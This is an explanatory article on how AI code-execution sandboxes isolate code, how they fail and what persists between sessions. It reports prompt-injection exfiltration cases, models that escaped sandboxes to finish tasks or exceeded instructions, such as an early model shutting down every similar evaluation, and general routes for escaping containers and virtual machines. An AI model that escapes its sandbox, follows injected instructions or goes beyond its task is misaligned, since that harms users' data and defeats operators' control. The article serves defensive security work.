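# Code-Execution Sandboxes for AI Models: What They Isolate, What Persists Between Sessions, and How They Fail

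## What a code-execution sandbox is and what it is meant to stop

A code-execution sandbox is an environment that runs programs while limiting the files, other programs and networks they can reach. AI companies connect sandboxes to language models so that a model can work out an answer by writing a program. The security researcher Sean Park explains in *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part II* that models need this because they generate the most likely next piece of text, which makes them weak at arithmetic, and a short script can compensate. A sandbox that a model provider or cloud company runs for its customers is a hosted interpreter. OpenAI calls its version Code Interpreter, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its version the code execution tool. Other sandboxes run on a user's own computer and restrict assistants that edit and run software there.

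People use the word "sandboxing" loosely. In *Sandboxing and AI* (2026), the security engineer Ashley Kingscote observes that people who ask for it mostly want an agent (a model that acts through tools) to do what they would do themselves, without breaking anything or running up a bill. Kingscote describes seven layers that this requires, including limits on computing resources, separate boundaries around files and the network, and monitoring.

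### One request from upload to answer

Suppose a bookkeeper uploads a spreadsheet of salaries to a chatbot and asks for the average pay in each department. The file goes to the provider's storage and then into a sandbox. In OpenAI's *Code Interpreter*, this happens automatically to any file in the model's input. The model, which runs on different servers, receives the question and writes a few lines of Python. The Python is still only text when a program called the harness, which passes messages between the model and its tools, sends it to the sandbox.

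In Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, the sandbox is a Linux system with one processor, 5 GiB of memory and a stock of common data-analysis libraries. It runs the script and returns the script's printed output, any error messages, and a number that marks success or failure. The model reads all this as more text. If an odd column heading causes an error, the model can correct the script and try again before answering the bookkeeper. The service collects any files, such as charts or new spreadsheets, that a command leaves in a designated output folder and offers them for download. Everything else stays in the sandbox.

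Park inferred a similar route inside ChatGPT from the programs running in its sandbox. A small web server there received files and Python code from ChatGPT's own servers and returned the results.

The model runs outside the sandbox. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* calls the model and its harness the "brain" and the sandbox one of the "hands". The two are separate enough that Claude can start reasoning before any container exists, according to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*.

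Breaking out of a sandbox does not by itself give access to a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that anyone would need to run a copy. Code that gets out reaches the machine underneath the sandbox, or a network, and would still have to get into the more heavily guarded systems that store the weights. Anthropic made this point in the April 2026 system card, or safety report, for its model Claude Mythos Preview, after an early version had broken out of a test sandbox when instructed to. The sandbox computer was separate from the system running the model, and the model showed no ability to reach its own weights or any internal service.

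That finding covers one test and one layout, and an escape can do serious harm without reaching the model's weights. Anthropic's hosted agents once kept the harness, the access credentials and the generated code in a single container. To steal the credentials, an attacker only had to persuade Claude to read its own environment, and could then have used them to start new sessions without the original restrictions. The engineers considered limiting what the credentials allowed, but that would have meant assuming there were things Claude could not do with them. They moved the credentials out of the sandbox's reach instead.

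### The parts of the machine

A sandbox runs on a machine called the host. The kernel, the core of the host's operating system, controls memory, files, devices and network connections. Ordinary programs cannot access these directly, so they send the kernel requests known as system calls. When the bookkeeper's script opens the spreadsheet, it makes a system call, and the kernel either carries out the request or rejects it. Much of sandbox engineering consists of deciding which kernel handles these calls and how many of them it allows.

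A container is a group of running programs that can see only part of a machine, with their own folders and list of processes. It usually shares the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel could let a program escape. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, so programs inside it don't call the host's kernel directly. Providers also use designs such as gVisor, a program that handles most system calls in place of the host kernel, and microVMs, which are small virtual machines.

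Product labels are a poor guide to which of these a customer gets. OpenAI defines a Code Interpreter container as "a fully sandboxed virtual machine". The containers behind claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, run on gVisor, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*.

A session is one continuous use of a sandbox, from creation to expiry, with its own files and running programs. A tenant is a customer whose data must stay apart from other customers' data on the same service. The bookkeeper's firm is a single tenant and may have dozens of sessions open at once. Egress is network traffic leaving a sandbox. Much of it begins with a lookup in DNS, the system that turns a name such as example.com into a network address. The lookup is itself a message to another machine.

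### Four promises in the word "isolated"

A provider that describes a sandbox as isolated may be promising any of four things.

| Promise | What it means for the salary spreadsheet |
|---|---|
| Code cannot reach the host | The script can average the salaries but cannot read the host's own files or interfere with its other programs |
| Sessions cannot reach each other | No other session, a stranger's or the bookkeeper's own, can read or change the file |
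| Data cannot leave over the network | The script cannot send the salaries to an outside address |
| Nothing remains afterward | When the session ends, the file, the script and anything the script started are gone |

Each promise depends on different engineering, and a service can keep one while breaking another or never offering it. Anthropic states that the sandboxes for its code execution tool are fully isolated from the host and from each other, and have no internet access. It does not promise to erase everything after a request. A customer who sends back a sandbox's identifier can use the earlier files for up to 30 days. A bookkeeper can therefore ask for a chart tomorrow without uploading the salaries again, but the salaries remain on the service.

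OpenAI's hosted sandboxes for agents have a different gap. Each session gets a separate workspace, but outbound network access is on by default. Customers can turn it off or restrict it to named hosts, and it is off in OpenAI's own example, in which an agent adds up three numbers.

An early version of Code Interpreter had no internet access, but it did not fully separate a user's sessions from one another. A developer who had helped build it explained the design in 2023, in the comments on the LessWrong post *Jailbreaking GPT-4's code interpreter*. OpenAI provided only one sandbox per user, so files from simultaneous sessions could overlap on disk. The developer called this "a bit surprising" and said it had no security impact. That is fair if the concern is one customer reading another's files, but less convincing if a malicious document in one conversation can alter a salary file in another.

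Harm is also possible when all four promises hold. Park showed that a malicious instruction could leave a program running in the background of a ChatGPT sandbox. The program replaced links in documents the user uploaded later with links to phishing sites. It never left the sandbox and stopped when the session ended, but sessions could last several hours, and the user might have shared the altered documents with colleagues in that time.

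### Escapes and leaks

An escape happens when code in a sandbox gains access to a system that the boundary should have kept it out of. If the bookkeeper's script took control of the host, that would be an escape even if the script never read the salaries. A leak happens when data leaves a sandbox or crosses between sessions, whether or not any code escapes. The script would cause a leak if it posted the salaries to a web address that the sandbox's rules allowed, even though the boundary would have worked as configured.

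Anthropic has described a real case of the latter kind. Its desktop product Claude Cowork ran in a virtual machine that could contact only approved destinations, including Anthropic's service. An outside researcher reported that a malicious file in the user's folder could carry hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to that account. The network filter allowed the upload because the destination was on the approved list. Anthropic concluded that the sandbox "worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated". It has since changed the filter to reject any key other than the session's own.

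Stronger isolation of the virtual machine would not have prevented this. Even a sandbox with no network connection is designed to let data out in one way, through the output it returns to the model. If the model can also send e-mail or fetch web pages with other tools, the data may leave through them.

### Where dangerous code comes from

Anthropic sorts the risks of agents into user misuse, model misbehavior and outside attackers. For sandboxes, it helps to split misbehavior into mistakes and the pursuit of the model's own goals, since these test a boundary in different ways, and this gives four sources of dangerous code.

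The most obvious threat is a malicious user, who might upload a spreadsheet as a pretext and then ask for code that attacks the host or neighboring sessions. Companies that rent out computers have traditionally worried about this. Anthropic says that most of its work before launching code execution on claude.ai went into protecting its own infrastructure and protecting tenants from one another.

In a prompt injection, an honest user gives the model a file that contains malicious instructions. The bookkeeper received the spreadsheet from a supplier, and one cell contains text addressed to the model, which the model wrongly follows as an instruction. *Sandlock* (2026) describes this as a problem of untrusted data rather than untrusted code. The danger is greatest when the same model context combines private data, outside content and a way to communicate externally. The salary spreadsheet in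 a sandbox with an open network meets all three conditions.

Training reduces the risk of prompt injection but does not eliminate it. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that single injection attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time on one benchmark, and that 100 adaptive attempts raised the figure to around 5–6%. Hostile text is even harder for the model to recognize when it comes through the user, because the request does not look out of place. In an internal exercise, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into pasting in a prompt that looked like routine setup work but included a step that sent login credentials to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs.

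An agent can run dangerous code that the model did not write. The threats listed in *AgentBouncer* (2026) include malicious scripts that were already in the working environment, perhaps inside a downloaded package, and that an agent runs by accident.

A model can do damage by mistake, without an attacker. Its script might overwrite the only copy of the salary file or fill the disk. When a researcher asked an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to end one evaluation, it shut down every similar evaluation running at the company, despite specific warnings to be careful. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, cites a measurement in which agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1%. None of the access-control papers in the survey addressed this problem.

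The remaining source is a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. The published cases so far mostly fall between this and an honest mistake. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish their assigned task. It attributes the worst incidents with early versions of Claude Mythos Preview to the same motive, and is "fairly confident" that they did not reflect an unrelated hidden goal. For the person building the sandbox, the model's motive matters less than its persistence. A buggy script usually crashes when the sandbox blocks it, but a capable model trying to get around the restriction will look for another way. Anthropic notes that its more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding routes that nobody thought to block.

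A good boundary works the same way against all four. Rashidi argues that a perfectly aligned model can still do damage if nothing limits its actions, and that an attacker who has fully taken over a model gains nothing if the system refuses the action. For example, credentials that never enter the sandbox are safe there from the thief, the poisoned spreadsheet and the overeager model.

### Why the attacker starts inside

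A hosted interpreter lets customers run code on somebody else's machine as a paid service. In an ordinary break-in, gaining that ability is the intruder's goal. The intruder must first find a flaw or steal a password, and defenders put much of their effort into preventing that step. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly lists code injection, in which untrusted input ends up as code that an agent runs, as a vulnerability separate from sandbox escape.

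OpenAI's bug bounty rules reflect this. According to the rules quoted in Willison's *OpenAI Public Bug Bounty* (2024), running code inside the Python sandbox is "an intended product feature" and out of scope, and anyone who claims to have run code outside it must attach system details as proof. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) describes a bounty policy that also counts sandboxed execution only if it demonstrably escapes. A separate OpenAI program, reported by SecurityWeek, covers third-party prompt injection and data theft.

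The developer who commented on the 2023 LessWrong post said that users could look at and run anything in the sandbox, as they could on a machine rented from a cloud company. The developer added that neither the Python interpreter nor the model's refusals served as a security barrier, and that the model was a poor source of information about its own limits. A chatbot that tells the bookkeeper it can read only one folder may therefore be wrong.

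All the protection has to come from the sandbox's outer boundary and from keeping anything valuable out of the sandbox. Elsewhere, an administrator might reasonably put off fixing a flaw that only someone already running code on the machine could use, but not on a hosted interpreter, where every customer runs code.

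## The boundary between sandboxed code and the host machine

A bookkeeper's script that averages salaries has to make a system call to open the spreadsheet. The Linux kernel offers about 340 system calls, backed by tens of millions of lines of code, according to shayon.dev's *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (2026), a developer's guide to the main designs. Code that can make a system call can try to exploit a bug in the kernel code that handles it. A sandbox protects the host by letting untrusted code reach as little of the host's kernel code as possible.

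### Opening a file in an ordinary container

In an ordinary container, the script runs as a normal process on the host, with restrictions. When it tries to open the spreadsheet, the processor switches from the script to the host's kernel. The kernel first checks the request against a filter called seccomp, which determines the system calls the container may make. Docker, a widely used container program, blocks 40 to 50 system calls by default, including those that load extensions into the kernel or trace other processes. It has to allow calls that open files because almost every program uses them. The filter also cannot allow the spreadsheet while blocking a password file, because it can check the type of call and a few numbers but not the file name, which is in the script's memory.

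The kernel then looks for the file in the script's mount namespace. A namespace gives a process its own version of some part of the system, and Linux has eight kinds. The mount namespace provides a separate tree of folders, so the script finds the spreadsheet in the container's tree and the host's own folders do not appear. Other namespaces cover the list of running processes, network connections and user accounts. If the script has permission to read the file, the kernel opens it and returns a number that the script uses for later reads.

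Control groups track and limit the container's use of memory, processor time and disk. They can stop a runaway script from taking resources that other programs on the host need, but a script that stays within its limits can still attack the kernel.

shayon.dev calls namespaces "visibility walls, not security boundaries". The script cannot see the host's files, but the kernel that hides them also runs the script's requests. All the containers on a host share that kernel's network code, file caches and memory management. If the kernel mishandles a malformed network packet, every one of them is exposed.

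The programs that create and manage containers also need to be secure. One of these is containerd, which runs in the background and starts containers on request. Its threat model treats access to its control socket, through which it receives commands, as equivalent to administrator access to the host. Its developers do not try to defend it against its own plug-ins, so an operator has to fully trust any plug-in they install.

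### The same request in gVisor

gVisor puts a second kernel between the script and the host. The host kernel catches the script's call without carrying it out, and control passes to the Sentry, an ordinary program that imitates a Linux kernel. The Sentry has its own versions of around 200 system calls, enough for most software. It looks up the file name in its own records and decides whether the script may open the file.

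The Sentry has no direct access to the host's file system. If the spreadsheet is stored there, the Sentry accesses it through the Gofer, a separate process that handles files for it over a restricted protocol. For anything else it needs from the host, the Sentry can use only about 70 system calls. Its own code constructs those calls, so the script has much less influence over what reaches the host kernel than it would in a container.

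The number of calls is only a rough measure of protection. Some calls have featured in many more past attacks than others, and a secure runtime may pass some requests through almost unchanged. *SecQuant*, a study from IBM Research, therefore combined an analysis of many known exploits with experiments on which calls each runtime passes to the host.

gVisor's developers wrote the Sentry in Go, a language that prevents many of the memory errors behind kernel attacks. They also restrict the Sentry itself with Linux's own isolation features, according to gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents*. The Sentry has nonetheless had security flaws. Choosing gVisor amounts to a bet that a small team can check this smaller body of code more thoroughly than anyone can secure the whole of Linux.

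gVisor does not automatically separate jobs that share one of its sandboxes. A provider that runs several scripts in the same sandbox has to give each its own namespaces, filters and temporary storage. A script that broke out of its namespace would still face the Sentry instead of the host kernel, but the other scripts would have lost a layer of protection.

### The same request in a Firecracker microVM

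Firecracker, which Amazon developed for its cloud services, gives each sandbox a small virtual machine with its own Linux kernel, called the guest kernel. The script's system call goes to the guest kernel, which finds the spreadsheet, checks the permissions and returns the result. If the spreadsheet is already in the guest's memory, the guest kernel handles the call without involving the host.

If not, the guest kernel requests certain numbered blocks of data from its simulated disk. The processor pauses the guest and transfers control to KVM, the part of the host's Linux kernel that runs virtual machines. KVM notifies Firecracker, an ordinary process on the host, which reads the blocks from a file that stands in for the disk. Because the request is for blocks, the host does not have to interpret the guest's file names or folders.

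The guest kernel may contain as many flaws as the host's. A script that exploits a flaw in the guest kernel takes over the virtual machine, but the processor still prevents it from reading the host's memory. Firecracker's developers left out features that would give an attacker more code to probe, such as adding processors to a running machine or giving a guest direct access to a GPU. Cloud Hypervisor, a similar program, offers both. A spreadsheet script needs neither feature, but heavier AI workloads often need the GPU.

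### What each design trusts and what it costs

| | Ordinary container | gVisor | Firecracker microVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| What answers the script's call | Host kernel | Sentry, with the Gofer for host files | Guest kernel |
| Code that must be sound | Host kernel and the programs that set up containers | Sentry, Gofer and the host kernel code they use | KVM, Firecracker and the processor's virtualization features |
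| What an attacker inside must find | One usable flaw or a setup mistake | Usually a flaw in the Sentry, then another in what the Sentry can reach | A flaw in KVM, Firecracker or the processor |

Ordinary containers add little overhead because they share one kernel and don't need simulated hardware. MITRE's *MID 015*, an entry in a catalog of protective measures for device designers, cites this as their advantage over virtual machines. It also says that containers are generally considered the weaker form of isolation, because a kernel usually exposes more to attack than a hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines.

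gVisor slows down system calls. When Ethan Young and colleagues measured it in 2019, simple calls took 2.2 times as long as in an ordinary container, and opening a file through the Gofer took 216 times as long. gVisor adopted a new default method of intercepting calls in 2023, so these figures are a better guide to which operations are slow than to how slow they are now. The bookkeeper opens only one spreadsheet and would not notice the delay, but a program that opens thousands of small files might become much slower.

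A microVM has to start a kernel and keep it in memory. Firecracker's engineers reported in 2020 that it could start a microVM in under 125 milliseconds and used less than 5 MB of memory beyond the guest's own, though the guest can use much more than that. gVisor's developers argue that idle microVMs tie up memory, whereas gVisor returns unused memory to the host as an ordinary container does. However, they are promoting a rival design and give no measurements on the page where they make this argument. A provider can avoid most of the startup delay by saving a snapshot of a ready machine and restoring copies of it, which takes milliseconds.

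These drawbacks help explain who uses which design. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) reports that large providers typically run models' code in microVMs or gVisor, while much open-source agent software and local developer tooling uses standard Docker containers for speed and compatibility.

### How containers fail

*A Container Security Survey* (Jarkas, Ko and colleagues, 2025) sorts over 200 documented weaknesses in container systems into five layers. From top to bottom, they are: orchestration (the software that assigns containers to machines), the application inside the container, the engine and runtime that start and manage containers, the host's kernel, and the hardware. Marchand and colleagues used the same layers to build SandboxEscapeBench, a test of whether models can break out, but left out application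 flaws, which depend on the particular program, and hardware flaws, which are hard to test in a standard way.

When an operator has configured a container badly, code can escape without exploiting a software flaw. Docker's "privileged" mode removes the system-call filter, the limits on administrator powers and the barriers around devices. Developers sometimes turn it on to get one permission they need to build a second sandbox inside the container. The result has one new layer of isolation but lacks several of the original ones, and shayon.dev considers it arguably worse than an ordinary container.

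Other mistakes include giving the container write access to the host's folders or access to the socket that controls Docker. Marchand and colleagues estimate that a security professional with experience of container escapes could exploit the simplest mistakes of this kind in under half an hour. They note that such mistakes turn up in developer tools, improvised test systems and quickly built agent prototypes. People often build sandboxes for these settings in a hurry and without review.

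Runtime flaws affect the programs that set up a container. The best known of these programs is runc, which Docker and many other systems use. A flaw known as Leaky Vessels, which became public in January 2024, meant that runc could leave open a connection to a folder on the host when it handed control to the container. The mount namespace worked correctly, but code in the container could use that connection to reach the host's files. Rashidi, who confirmed the flaw in the US vulnerability database, notes that agent sandboxes inherit such weaknesses when they use the same components.

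Three more runc flaws followed in November 2025. runc covers sensitive files so that a container cannot use them to change the host kernel's settings. An attacker who changed the right file at the right moment during setup could redirect the covering step and gain write access to protected files. CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025), from the foundation that hosts many container projects, lists container escape and host crashes among the effects. It rates two of the flaws 7.3 out of 10 for severity. One of those two also bypassed the additional security checks that Linux can apply to file access.

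One of the flaws involves a "malicious config", according to CNCF's title for it. This makes it less dangerous to a hosted interpreter, because the provider normally chooses the configuration and the customer's code runs after setup has finished. The risk is greater for a service that lets customers supply their own container images or settings.

NanoVMs' *last year in container security* counted 16 container escapes between the start of 2025 and early February 2026. Half were in runtimes, and the rest were in orchestrators and other software that exposed a runtime to attack. The count suggests that the runc flaws were not isolated cases, but NanoVMs sells a competing technology, and the count does not show how many of the flaws an attacker could use against a well-configured service.

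A kernel flaw can let code escape a container even when the container is configured correctly and its runtime is sound. Past examples include errors in how Linux copies memory between processes or caches file contents. An attacker uses such an error to change read-only data and can then gain control of the kernel. In a 2026 incident at OpenAI, agents used a kernel flaw to break out of a containerized part of a software repository.

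iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*, by a container specialist, concludes from that incident that operators should stop running untrusted code on a shared kernel. The author also warns that user namespaces, a common remedy, can make matters worse. A user namespace makes an account that is an administrator inside the container an ordinary user outside it, which limits the damage after some escapes. It also lets ordinary programs use parts of the kernel that Linux otherwise reserves for administrators, and those parts have flaws too.

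### Attacks on virtual machines

The case for a separate kernel depends on the hypervisor being much harder to break than Linux itself. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes an August 2026 test of this assumption. An engineer at the security company told OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber to break out of a virtual machine on a development computer and read a file on the host. The virtual machine used KVM with QEMU, a large program that simulates many kinds of hardware.

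Trail of Bits counts three escapes, although the first attempt froze the host before it succeeded. In that attempt, the model used an attack it had built on a kernel flaw made public a few weeks earlier. After the engineer updated the kernel, the model turned to a library that gives virtual machines a network connection. The computer's Linux version still included an old copy of the library, which had one published flaw and another that the library's developers had since fixed without labeling it as a security problem. The model combined the two flaws to escape.

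The engineer then installed the latest versions of QEMU and the network library, with as few features as possible. After working for about 12 hours, the model escaped again by combining four flaws in QEMU, KVM and the network library. Three were zero-days. The fourth had already been fixed in mainline Linux, but the distributor had not passed on the fix because nobody had classified the flaw as a security issue.

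Firecracker did better because the model did not escape, though it froze the host through other flaws in the Linux kernel. The engineer thought it might have escaped with more time. Those flaws, too, already had fixes in the main version of Linux. A frozen host is still a serious failure for a provider, since every customer on that machine loses their session.

This was one engineer's test on a computer that was easier to attack than a cloud provider's should be. It ran an older version of Linux with protections against some processor flaws turned off, although the model could not reliably exploit that. The result still undermines the idea that a virtual machine is enough to protect the host. Firecracker also uses KVM, so a flaw in KVM can affect it however small its own code is. Much of Firecracker's advantage in this test probably came from the components it leaves out, since the third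 escape depended on QEMU and the network library as well as KVM. Virtual machines on one computer also share a processor, which can leak data between them without any escape.

Trail of Bits recommends a minimal design such as Firecracker, a Linux distribution that delivers fixes quickly, and close monitoring. It also suggests limiting how long an agent can work and giving it a fresh environment for each use. Short sessions therefore make a hosted interpreter more secure, because a model that needs 12 hours to find a way out may have only one hour to try.

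### The NCSC's advice on layers

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises organizations on computer security, published interim advice on autonomous agents on August 20, 2026. It warned that agents might escape a sandbox by finding and exploiting weaknesses in the controls around them, including configuration mistakes. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the agency encouraged organizations to use several layers of isolation and check their configurations regularly.

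The NCSC's advice includes a scale for isolating an agent's computing, from running alongside other work with no isolation to running on dedicated hardware. For particularly high-risk activities, the NCSC considers a disconnected environment the most robust approach, with tools and information downloaded in advance. It also advised organizations to separate the agent's execution from its supporting infrastructure and from the servers that run the model, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

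An ordinary container alone falls short of this advice. Its isolation mechanisms all depend on the same kernel, so one kernel flaw can defeat them all. A container inside a microVM comes closer, because an attacker who breaks out of the container reaches only the guest kernel. *Cloud security guidance*, a UK government document from 2014 that is no longer in force, similarly suggested that customers who doubted the separation on a shared application platform could build on rented infrastructure with stronger separation.

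### Administrator rights inside a sandbox

On Linux, the administrator account is called root. The significance of someone gaining root in an AI company's sandbox depends on which kernel recognizes the account, and it does not necessarily mean they have escaped.

In gVisor, the Sentry controls what root can do, and root's powers apply only within the sandbox. In *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, Perot and Chen (2026) deliberately ran an agent as root and explained that this gave it no root-level access to the host. In a microVM, root controls the guest kernel and could replace parts of it, but the processor and the hypervisor still separate the guest from the host. In an ordinary container without a user namespace, root is the same account as root on the host and is limited only by the container's restrictions, so an escape can immediately give an attacker control of the whole machine.

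In July 2025, the Dutch security company Eye Security reported that its researchers had gained root access in the sandbox where Microsoft's Copilot ran Python. A program running there as root looked for a helper program in a folder that ordinary code could write to, so a file the researchers planted ran with root privileges. They then found no useful files and no way out to the host. Microsoft rated the flaw as moderate and fixed it.

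That rating makes sense because the service already lets customers run any Python they like, and the customer had gained more control over a machine meant for that customer's use. Root would have mattered more if the provider had kept credentials or another customer's files in the sandbox and relied on account permissions to hide them. Root also helps an attacker prepare an escape, since it can usually make requests that an ordinary account cannot, and each of these reaches more of the kernel's code. In most SandboxEscapeBench tasks, Marchand and colleagues give the model root inside the container from the start, and the model must still find a way out.

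### A trusted program outside the sandbox

In the Copilot sandbox, a privileged program ran a file that less privileged code could write. If a program on the host likewise runs a file that sandboxed code can write, that code can escape without exploiting a flaw in the kernel or the hypervisor. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, July 2026), from the security company Pillar, reported seven such cases. They involved four products that let an AI agent work on a developer's computer: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity.

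Unlike hosted interpreters, coding agents that run on a developer's computer are usually sandboxed by permission rules that the operating system enforces, without a second kernel. In Cursor, according to shayon.dev, the agent can read most of the computer's files but can write only in the open project and a temporary folder, and it needs approval to use the network. These rules reduced interruptions by roughly 40% compared with asking the developer to approve every command. They are meant to contain a helpful but careless agent and would be weaker against a determined attacker.

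However, other programs on the computer trust the project folder. An editor reads build and test settings from it, and some of those settings are instructions to run a program. In several of Pillar's cases, the agent wrote or changed a file containing such settings, as its rules allowed. A program outside the sandbox later read the file and ran what it specified, with the developer's full permissions.

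Miner (2026), in *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran*, explains the seven findings for school technology staff. In three of the Cursor cases, the trusted programs were the editor's system for running commands after an agent's turn, its connection to the version-control program Git, and its Python extension. One of these cases involved a settings file for another company's product that Cursor also accepted. In an Antigravity case, the editor ran the agent's file the next time the developer opened the project.

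The agent's instructions could come through prompt injection, in a setup guide or project note that a developer downloaded. The result still counts as an escape, although the agent's own process never leaves the sandbox, so a monitor that watches only that process might record nothing unusual.

The remaining cases had other causes. Codex kept a list of safe commands that could run without approval, but it identified them only by name. One listed command normally just displays information, but with certain options it could also write a file. Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI could all give an agent access to Docker's control socket, which let the agent use Docker to do things its own rules forbade. containerd's developers would not consider that a flaw in the container software, because their threat model treats anyone with access to the socket as an administrator.

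In the other Antigravity case, the sandbox on Apple computers allowed everything its rules did not prohibit, and the developers had not anticipated every way the operating system could start a program. Rashidi cites stronger evidence that lists of prohibited actions tend to fail. Researchers collected 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub, had a language model propose ways around them, and tested the proposals in a sandbox. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists proved fragile, depending on the type of bypass.

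The companies disagreed about how serious the findings were. Cursor fixed the problems in its product. OpenAI fixed its list of safe commands and paid a reward for that report, but treated the Docker report as informational. The Gemini CLI team referred Pillar to its documentation. Google considered both Antigravity cases difficult to exploit because an attacker would have to trick a developer or get them to trust a malicious project, and Pillar's posts list no fix for either. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them* reported that three vendors had issued patches, but Miner's account of the individual findings shows fixes from only Cursor and OpenAI.

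Google's objection has some merit, but developers often download and open other people's projects. A hacking contest in Berlin in 2026 tested coding agents under similar conditions. According to Rashidi, entrants had to attack through a common use of the agent, such as opening a web page or a code repository, and could not rely on unsafe settings. They demonstrated flaws in Codex, Cursor and Anthropic's Claude Code, although the companies already knew about some of the flaws.

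A stronger kernel boundary would not have prevented most of Pillar's cases. If a developer moves the agent into a microVM but shares the project folder with it, an editor on the host can still run what the agent writes there. Cohen and colleagues recommend asking for approval before an agent creates or changes files that can start programs, and running helper programs under the agent's own restrictions where possible. They also recommend that products record whether a person or an agent wrote each file. Pillar sells software that does such tracking, so it has an interest in that last recommendation, but the patches from Cursor and OpenAI support its account of the flaws.

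## Which files and program state survive between sessions

Some providers delete a sandbox's contents within minutes, while others keep them for a month. A bookkeeper who averages the salaries in a spreadsheet on Monday may find the file gone when returning to chart them on Tuesday.

If the provider pauses the sandbox overnight and restarts it the next day, the bookkeeper is still in the same session. After the sandbox expires, the salaries can reach a new sandbox only from a copy kept elsewhere, such as the provider's file storage or the bookkeeper's own computer.

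### How long five providers keep a sandbox

Anthropic offers a code execution tool, and OpenAI offers Code Interpreter and newer sandboxes for agents. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells AgentCore Code Interpreter, which developers can connect to their own agents. Microsoft calls the equivalent service on its Azure cloud "dynamic sessions". Google offers code execution with its Gemini models.

The companies differ in how much they disclose about isolating these sandboxes. According to Microsoft's *Serverless code interpreter sessions in Azure Container Apps*, the company's Hyper-V hypervisor isolates each session. AWS's *Session management*, written while AgentCore was in preview, describes a dedicated microVM for each tool session. AWS's *Execute code and analyze data using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter* mentions only a "containerized environment", which could mean a container inside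 a microVM. Google's *Code execution* and Anthropic's documentation for its tool don't name an isolation technology.

The time limits also work differently. OpenAI's Code Interpreter has a timer that restarts with each use, while under AWS's *StartCodeInterpreterSession* the timer runs from the start of the session "regardless of ongoing activity".

| Service | Stated isolation | What persists between requests | Idle limit | Absolute limit |
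|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, code execution tool | Container, technology not named | Files, plus Python variables in newer versions | Checkpoint after about 5 minutes | 30 days from creation |
| OpenAI, Code Interpreter | "Fully sandboxed virtual machine" | Files and Python variables | 20 minutes | None stated |
| OpenAI, agent sandboxes | Not named | Files | 1 hour without activity or keep-alive signals | None stated |
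| AWS, AgentCore Code Interpreter | MicroVM | Files and Python variables | None stated | 15 minutes by default, 8 hours at most |
| Microsoft, dynamic sessions | Hyper-V boundary | Files | Customer chooses | None stated |
| Google, Gemini code execution | Not named | Nothing documented | None stated | 30 seconds of running time |

The companies do not date this documentation, and the limits may change.

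Keep-alive signals are automatic messages that mark a sandbox as still in use. OpenAI's agent sandboxes receive them even between a user's requests, so a session does not necessarily end when the user sends nothing for an hour.

The same tool can also have different limits on another company's cloud. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models and Code Interpreter through Azure. In a reply to the forum post *Azure OpenAI Code Interpreter* (Akundy, 2025), a Microsoft support moderator said that containers on Azure usually last about an hour, with an idle limit of 20 minutes. A forum reply is weak evidence for a time limit, but it is a reason not to assume that OpenAI's own rules apply on Azure.

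### From creation to expiry

Anthropic creates a new container for each request unless the customer's application sends back the ID of an earlier one. It loads any attached files into the container in advance and bills for the container's time even if Claude never runs any code. If a bookkeeper attaches a salary spreadsheet only to ask what a column heading means, the spreadsheet still reaches the sandbox. In its automatic mode, OpenAI's Code Interpreter reuses an active container from earlier in the conversation if there is one, and otherwise creates a new one.

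A running sandbox keeps files on its disk and the variables of a running Python program in its memory. In the basic version of Anthropic's tool, Claude saves each Python script as a file and runs it as a command. The variables disappear when the script finishes, so the next script has to load its data again. Versions dated January 2026 or later can keep Python running between requests, with the data still loaded, but only with programmatic tool calling, which lets Claude's code use tools that the customer provides. In AWS's Code Interpreter, variables and files persist between calls within a session, according to Serverless, a maker of cloud deployment software.

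Programmatic tool calling can also leave a program paused between two requests. For example, if Claude's script needs a figure from the bookkeeper's payroll database, it pauses while Anthropic passes the query to the customer's application, then continues when the answer arrives. According to Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, the script receives an error if no answer arrives within about four minutes.

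The documentation covers background programs in less detail. OpenAI warns that closing the connection that reports an agent's progress does not cancel the task, so the agent can keep working after the user's application disconnects. Azure limits each execution to 220 seconds, although the session can last longer.

After about five minutes without activity, Anthropic saves a copy of the sandbox, called a checkpoint. Checkpoints let a provider stop an idle machine and use its memory and processor for other work. The customer's application can later restore the sandbox by sending a request with the container's ID.

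The contents of a restored sandbox depend on what the provider saved. A copy of the disk is enough to restore files, but restoring variables and running programs also requires a copy of the memory. Microsoft's *Dynamic Sessions and Sandboxes* describes a service, separate from dynamic sessions and still in preview, that has suspend modes for both memory and disk. It also lets customers take and restore snapshots, which dynamic sessions do not allow.

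Anthropic does not say whether its checkpoints include programs running in the background. In Park's attack on ChatGPT's sandbox, the hidden program stopped only when the session ended. If Anthropic's checkpoints save memory, a similar program could resume weeks later. Even if they save only the disk, any malicious file would remain for a later script to run.

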